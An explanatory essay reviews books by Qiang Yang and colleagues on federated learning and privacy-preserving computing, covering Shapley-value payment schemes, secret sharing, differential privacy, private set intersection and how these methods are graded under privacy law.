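What a company should conclude depends on its data and its model. Valadi and colleagues studied images and leave open whether their findings hold for tables of records, the kind of data banks and hospitals mostly have. The Chinese hospitals' stroke model was closer to the one-neuron example than to a modern image system. Averaging over many patients and steps would have made an attack harder, but relying on that alone would be unwise.

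This uncertainty affected a project in Sweden, where two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the providers did not extend the project. They add that the regulator has since softened its position, provided that organisations assess the risks properly. The privacy chapters in the volume that Yang and colleagues edited give good reasons to doubt that federated learning automatically complies with rules such as the GDPR, although Springer's description of the book presents the technique as compliant.

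### Paying for an average contribution

The incentive chapters start from an obstacle Yang had described in 2019, that companies that may be competitors have to agree on how to divide what a joint model earns. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020), a chapter by Lingjuan Lyu and others, lists several rules for doing this. The members can split the money equally, or pay each member according to what it could achieve alone, the improvement it brings when it joins, or the loss it would cause by leaving. The most influential rule is the Shapley value, from game theory, which pays each member according to its average marginal contribution.

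Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time with no one's data, 60 per cent with A's, 70 per cent with B's and 80 per cent with both. Whichever joins first, A adds 10 percentage points and B adds 20. These are their Shapley values, so B gets two thirds of the money.

The order makes no difference in this example, but it usually does because datasets overlap. If A and B together reach only 75 per cent, A adds 0.10 when it joins first but 0.05 when it joins second, and B adds 0.20 or 0.15. Paying by order of arrival would encourage participants to rush to join first. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving A 0.075 and B 0.175, which add up to the whole gain of 0.25. It also gives equal contributors equal payments and gives nothing to a participant that never improves the model. When one dataset serves several purposes, its values for each can be added. The Shapley value is the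 only rule with all these properties.

The largest hospital in the stroke study gained almost nothing from the joint model. A Shapley payment could compensate such a participant for helping the others.

The value is hard to compute because, in principle, each possible group of participants requires training a separate model. Each participant is either in or out of a group, so n participants form 2ⁿ groups. That makes four groups for two participants, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty.

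Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* by valuing each training round separately. The server already has the updates from each round, so it can combine them in different groups, test each resulting model and calculate Shapley values without any retraining. A participant's total value is the sum of its values over all rounds. In their experiments the server chose 10 of 100 participants per round, so an exact calculation needs at most 1,024 tests a round instead of 2¹⁰⁰ complete training runs. Testing a random sample of the groups reduces the work further.

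The method was reasonably good at finding bad data. Wang and colleagues gave 20 of the 100 participants some wrong labels and checked whether these participants received low values. When participants had different kinds of data, the method was better at finding those with wrong labels than measuring the loss from leaving each participant out. When their data was similar, the two methods did about equally well.

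Wang and colleagues acknowledge the method's failures. Early rounds improve a model most, so participants that the server happens to choose early earn more. Rescaling the rounds made bad data easier to detect, but the payments no longer added up to the total gain. A participant also earns nothing in rounds when the server doesn't select it, so two companies with identical data can receive different amounts. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) criticises the method as potentially unfair.

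### What a payment scheme needs from its members

The fairness of payments based on the Shapley value depends on the test set used to measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of examples, but real partners would have to agree on one, and their choice would affect how much each earns. If the test patients are mostly elderly, hospitals with elderly patients earn more. A hospital with unusual patients may earn little, even though doctors elsewhere need its data for their rare cases.

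The calculation also assumes that the updates are genuine, but participants whose income depends on a score have a reason to inflate it. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

The methods in the two halves of the book can also conflict. To value the participants, the server must test their updates separately or in small groups. But secure aggregation, one of the main privacy defences, uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of all updates. A federation that pays by Shapley value must therefore give up that protection or find a way to calculate the values under encryption. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to detect because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, nobody can inspect individual updates for tampering if the server sees only their sum.

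Another problem is that a model may not earn anything until long after it is trained. Yang, Han Yu and six colleagues, including two more of the textbook's authors, proposed the Federated Learning Incentivizer to address this. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, explains how it pays participants in instalments as revenue comes in. The scheme tracks each participant's "regret", roughly the amount still owed for its contribution, and how long the participant has waited. Each instalment aims to raise the benefit to the whole group while keeping regret and waiting time as even as possible. According to the abstract of the journal version, *A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning*, the scheme divides a given budget. It does not guarantee that the model will earn enough to pay everyone.

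There seems to be no published account of a working federation that pays its members in these ways. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* that pricing contributions is hard in practice and that payment after training may encourage participants to abandon the collaboration. They propose giving better versions of the model to those who contribute more, during training. The usual reward is simpler: Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) expect participants to receive the joint model, or its predictions in vertical learning, in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*. This is often too little for companies that cannot make a business case for joining, as several of those interviewed in 2025 could not.

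### Which chapters researchers cite

Researchers cite the volume's chapters individually, and the book as a whole seems to have had no scholarly reviews. Papers on data valuation cite its incentive chapters. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) cites the chapter by Wang and colleagues and another on valuation by Shuyue Wei and others. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) also cites Wang and colleagues, and *DU-Shapley* (2023) cites a chapter by Mingshu Cong and others on the game theory of incentives.

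The most influential idea in the privacy part, reconstruction from gradients, had already appeared in a 2019 conference paper by Zhu, Liu and Han. Valadi et al. and Guo et al. both trace this line of attack to that paper.

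## The book on privacy-preserving computing, 2022–2023

In the first two books, encryption and noise mostly serve to protect federated learning. The third, *Privacy-preserving Computing for Big Data Analytics and AI*, covers seven methods, including federated learning. In the preface, Chen and Yang write that knowledge of the field was scattered across journal papers, talks, blogs and tutorials, with no common classification. At a China Computer Federation seminar, they found that interested professors and students were unclear about what the field included. They had also held long discussions about federated learning with the Hong Kong Science and Technology Park, which wanted to help start-ups but could not easily access its companies' sensitive data.

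The writing took more than a year, and other people did much of the work. The preface credits ten doctoral students, researchers and engineers with contributions to particular chapters. Zhenghang Ren is the only one credited for the chapter on federated learning, and Tianjian Chen, a coauthor of the textbook, worked on the case studies. Nobody is credited for chapter 1, a history of the field, or chapter 11, a forecast, so Kai Chen and Yang probably wrote those.

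### Encrypted computation and the rest

Chen and Yang divide the field into two categories. "Encrypted computation" relies on cryptography alone and comes with a proof that participants who compute Y = f(X₁, X₂, …) from their inputs X₁, X₂, … learn only Y. "Privacy-preserving computation" covers methods that use other tools, or compromise on encryption, to run faster, including federated learning, differential privacy and trusted execution environments. This term is easy to confuse with the "privacy-preserving computing" of the book's title, which covers both categories.

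The definition of the second half also includes dividing the proceeds after the computation, so the new scheme still covers Yang's concern with incentives. But the boundary between the two halves is not sharp. Vertical federated learning uses homomorphic encryption at almost every step, and Chen and Yang list the 2017 paper by Hardy and others under encrypted computation, although Hardy and others call their method federated learning in the title.

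### Adding two secrets on two servers

Secret sharing, the subject of chapter 2, splits a number into pieces that look random. Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients they have in total with a rare disease. One has 30 and the other 50, and neither wants to reveal its figure. They use two servers run by different organisations and calculate modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits.

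The first hospital picks 85 at random for server A and sends 45 to server B, because 85 + 45 = 130, which counts as 30. The second hospital splits its 50 into 61 and 89 in the same way.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 85 | 45 | 30 |
| Second hospital | 61 | 89 | 50 |
| Total | 46 | 34 | 80 |

Each server adds the two numbers it received and publishes the result. Anyone can then add 46 and 34 to get 80. Server A learns nothing from the 85, because without the missing piece the original figure could be any number from 0 to 99, and no amount of computing power would narrow that down. But if the two servers work together, they can recover both figures.

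Multiplication is harder because the product of the two secrets, (85 + 45) × (61 + 89), includes 85 × 89, and neither server has both of those numbers. The servers must therefore exchange more masked values for each multiplication, and training a model takes a great many multiplications. This helps explain why Chen and Yang call communication the bottleneck of secure multi-party computation.

Even a perfect protocol can't hide what the answer reveals. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own figure from the total of 80 and learn the other's. Chen and Yang give the example of two millionaires who use encryption to find out who is richer. One comparison reveals little, but the results of many can be combined. If the other's fortune is below $1 billion, a millionaire who enters a different figure each time needs only ten well-chosen comparisons to place it within a range of about $1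 million.

The other two cryptographic tools in the book, oblivious transfer and garbled circuits, are often used together. In oblivious transfer, a receiver picks one of a sender's messages without the sender learning which one or the receiver learning the rest. A garbled circuit breaks a calculation down into simple logic gates and encrypts the signals going in and out of each gate. One party prepares the circuit and the other runs it.

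### Noise, encryption and hardware

Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal about any one person. Chen and Yang lead up to the definition with randomised response, a survey technique. Before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question, each person flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip decide whether they say yes or no. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. A single yes proves little, but the researcher can estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40 per cent say yes, the true share is about 30 per cent, because 0.25 + 0.30/2 = 0.40.

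The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

So changing one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. In the survey, the factor is (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, which makes ε about 1.1. With ε = 0.1 the factor is only about 1.11, but this requires more noise. Repeated answers also weaken the protection, since ten answers with ε = 0.1 each guarantee only ε = 1 overall.

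Homomorphic encryption schemes differ in which calculations they allow on encrypted data. The Paillier scheme from the shop and bank example can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them by each other. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, allows both operations without limit, so it can in principle run any calculation, though very slowly.

A trusted execution environment avoids the slow arithmetic. The data arrive encrypted, and a protected area of the processor decrypts them and runs an ordinary program on them. Even the machine's administrator should not be able to see into that program. The data owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Chen and Yang acknowledge that the security is not complete.

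### How a bank finds shared customers

Chapter 10 describes nine areas of use, including advertising, genetics and government. The first section, on financial marketing and risk control, combines several of the tools. Chen and Yang index private set intersection there, a way of finding the entries that two lists share, followed by homomorphic encryption, vertical linear regression and FATE. The shop and the bank had to find the customers they had in common before they could use vertical linear regression to train their joint model.

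Exchanging hashed phone numbers would not be safe. A hash function turns each number into a fixed code that is hard to reverse, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and compare the codes. In their introduction, Chen and Yang warn that yes-or-no data has the same weakness, because an attacker has only two codes to try.

The usual remedy, based on the RSA encryption scheme, makes the codes depend on a secret number. Suppose the bank's public number is 3, its secret number is 7, and both companies calculate modulo 33, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. One of the shop's customers has the code 5.

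1. The shop picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the bank's public power: 2³ = 8. It sends the bank 5 × 8 = 40, which counts as 7.
2. The bank raises this 7 to its secret power, gets 28 and sends it back.
3. The shop divides by its random number and gets 14. This is what 5⁷ comes to modulo 33, which the shop could not have calculated without the bank's secret.
4. The bank raises its own customers' codes to the seventh power and sends the list. If 14 is on it, the two companies share this customer.

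Real keys are hundreds of digits long. The bank sees only the masked number, and the shop can check only the people it asks about. But a dishonest shop could ask about people who are not its customers and find out whether they have accounts at the bank.

### A history that ends with federated learning

The first chapter arranges the field into four stages and says that each supplied something the previous one lacked. Chen and Yang summarise them in a chart that compares, among other things, speed and compliance with privacy law:

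| Stage | Milestones | Speed against unencrypted computing | Legal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Secret sharing, 1979; garbled circuits, 1986 | Up to a million times slower | Compliant |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | Nearly the same | Partially compliant |
| Centralised encrypted computing | Trusted hardware, 2006 and 2013; fully homomorphic encryption, 2009 | Hardware nearly the same; encryption a million times slower | Conflicts with most privacy laws |
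| Federated learning | Horizontal, 2016; vertical and transfer, 2018 | Depends on the implementation | Compliant |

Chen and Yang give a millionfold slowdown as the worst case for secure multi-party computation and as typical for fully homomorphic encryption. At that rate, one second of work would take more than eleven days. They give no figure for federated learning, which makes the comparison hard to use. Federated learning can run at nearly full speed if the participants send unprotected updates, but if they encrypt the updates, it takes on much of encryption's slowdown.

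The dates don't show a steady progression from one stage to the next either. Trusted hardware and differential privacy both start in 2006 but appear in different stages. The chart credits vertical federated learning to Yang in 2018, although the paper by Hardy and others came out a year earlier. The cases in chapter 10 use methods from all periods; the index lists garbled circuits under genetic research and randomised response under the collection of user statistics. These methods solve different problems, and federated learning has not replaced them.

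### What encryption leaves exposed

The legal grades are more doubtful. The grade for federated learning is based on the idea that the data stay where they are and the updates reveal nothing about them. Chen and Yang write on page 9 that exchanging model parameters does not expose the raw data. But on page 5 they warn that a participant may work out other participants' gradients from changes in its own copy of the model, and then infer private information from those gradients.

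A partial answer is that page 9 refers to "protected parameters", meaning that the participants encrypt their updates or add noise. But the warning on page 5 is about training that is already fully encrypted. The two hospitals from the first example of federated averaging show why this is possible. They had 100 and 300 records, and the new average for one weight was 3.5. The small hospital knows that it sent 2.0 itself. If it also knows the record counts, it can calculate the other hospital's value:

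(400 × 3.5 − 100 × 2.0) / 300 = 4.0.

Encrypting the messages to the server makes no difference, because the small hospital needs the new model to continue training. With more participants, the hospital would learn only a combined value for the others. Whether 4.0 reveals anything about a patient depends on the model and the training, as the research on reading records from gradients showed. But "does not expose raw data" is true only in the sense that nobody sends the records.

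### What data protection law requires

Chen and Yang state that they leave legislation and institutions out of the book, yet they grade each method by its legality. They base the grades on laws such as the GDPR, which they say require data to be "kept locally". They grade secure multi-party computation as compliant, although its participants exchange encrypted data, because in their view it does not publish local data. They argue that centralised methods do publish it, even when the owners encrypt it first. They are more cautious in the text than in the chart, writing only that centralised methods "may conflict" with such laws.

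The GDPR contains no general rule of that kind. It restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area, and otherwise requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for using personal data, collect no more than it needs and protect what it holds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an ordinary example of data sharing in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an outside agency for analysis. The records remain personal data and both companies have duties, but the GDPR does not forbid the transfer.

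China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also allows one company to give personal information to another, usually with the person's separate consent. Its localisation rule requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies with very large amounts of personal information to store that information in China, but not necessarily on their own premises. A bank that sent encrypted records to a secure server in Shanghai would not break the law merely by doing so.

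Keeping records in place does not by itself make federated learning comply with privacy law either. The clearest official treatment is *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* by Goldstein, Peñalba and de Salvador Carrasco (2025), published jointly by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish regulator. They say personal data may be present in the participants' own records, the updates and the finished model. Training on local records needs a legal basis even if no data leaves the premises. Updates and models should not be assumed to be anonymous and need to be assessed case by case. They also suggest trusted execution environments as a safeguard, although Chen and Yang put these in the category that conflicts with most privacy laws. The paper does not state official policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the chart.

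In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK's data protection regulator similarly tells organisations to combine federated learning with other protections if their risk assessment shows that updates could expose people.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, sets a stricter official test for finished models. According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Some federated models will pass this test, but not all.

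In vertical federated learning, the partners also need a lawful reason to disclose the list of their shared customers, because both partners see it and it is personal data under any interpretation.

### Google's turn to trusted hardware

Researchers at Google, where federated learning began, have since moved towards the kind of system that Chen and Yang mark as unlawful. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Katharine Daly, Brendan McMahan and colleagues propose defining federated learning by its privacy principles instead of by a fixed technical arrangement. One of their concerns is that phone users can't check whether Google's server adds the promised noise.

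Trusted hardware lets a phone check which program will process its data. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, and the phone can withhold the key to its data unless the fingerprint matches a program that outsiders have inspected. The phone then uploads encrypted data, and the protected program processes it centrally. Google has since used this approach in its phone keyboard to discover new words that people type.

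Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such processors, and Google benefits from a design that moves work from phones to its own machines, so this doesn't prove that hardware is safer. But it shows that where the data are may matter less than who can read them and for what purpose. Some Chinese specialists held a similar view when the book came out. In the newspaper article *隐私计算是打破“数据孤岛”的钥匙吗?* (沈, 2022), the cryptographer Yuan Chen said that combining hardware and software works better than software alone under the same conditions.

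### The case for the authors

On a generous reading, "compliant" means that federated learning makes compliance easier, and that claim is well supported. Goldstein and colleagues judge that exchanging updates is less risky than exchanging whole datasets, because reconstruction is difficult and recovers only a fraction of the records. They add that federated learning fits the principle of data minimisation and that one security breach is very unlikely to expose everybody's data. A hospital justifying a project to its regulator would probably rather propose federated learning than pooling its records.

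In September 2025, after the book appeared, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's, as Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. By this reasoning, a model update could be anonymous for a company that has no realistic way of tracing it to anyone, even though the hospital that sent it could trace it.

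The help is limited, though. Under the draft guidelines, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf has to judge the data from the other's point of view. The EDPB contrasts the retailer's agency with an independent research institute, which may judge for itself. A server that only averages updates on the hospitals' instructions looks more like the agency. The court's reasoning also applies to encrypted records sent to somebody without the key, so it improves the legal position of centralised methods too and does not restore the ranking. The guidelines are not yet final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation.

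Yang's research is more careful than the chart. In *No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning* (2022), Xiaojin Zhang, Yang, Kai Chen and two colleagues measure how much an attacker can still learn from a protected update (the privacy loss) and how much the protection worsens the model (the utility loss). They prove that a weighted sum of the two losses cannot fall below a constant that depends on the data and the task. Where that constant is well above zero, a federation that wants almost no privacy loss has to accept a less useful model.

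A companion paper of the same year, *Trading Off Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, adds the amount of computing and communication required, which is large for homomorphic encryption. These results set limits but don't show whether a particular bank's system leaks too much. Still, in them privacy is a matter of degree, whereas the words "compliant" and "conflict" suggest that the choice of method settles whether privacy is protected.

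The first chapter's ending is more cautious than its chart. Chen and Yang list compliance, speed and the lack of common standards between platforms as unsolved problems, and they write that no existing method is unconditionally secure. That last claim is too strong. In the two-server example, a single share reveals nothing however powerful the attacker's computer is, so the protection fails only if the servers collude.

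### Few citations and one short review

The book seems to have had little influence on research so far. Its Cambridge University Press page listed four citing works in April 2026. That count probably excludes citations of the Chinese edition, and researchers usually cite the original paper on a method instead of a textbook.

The page for Chen and Yang quotes an endorsement and one line from a review. In the endorsement, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research calls the book's concepts and techniques a foundation for safe AI. C. Tappert, who reviewed the book in *Choice*, a magazine for academic libraries, recommends it to "all readers interested in privacy-preserving computing". There appear to be no other published reviews in English, and none in Chinese.
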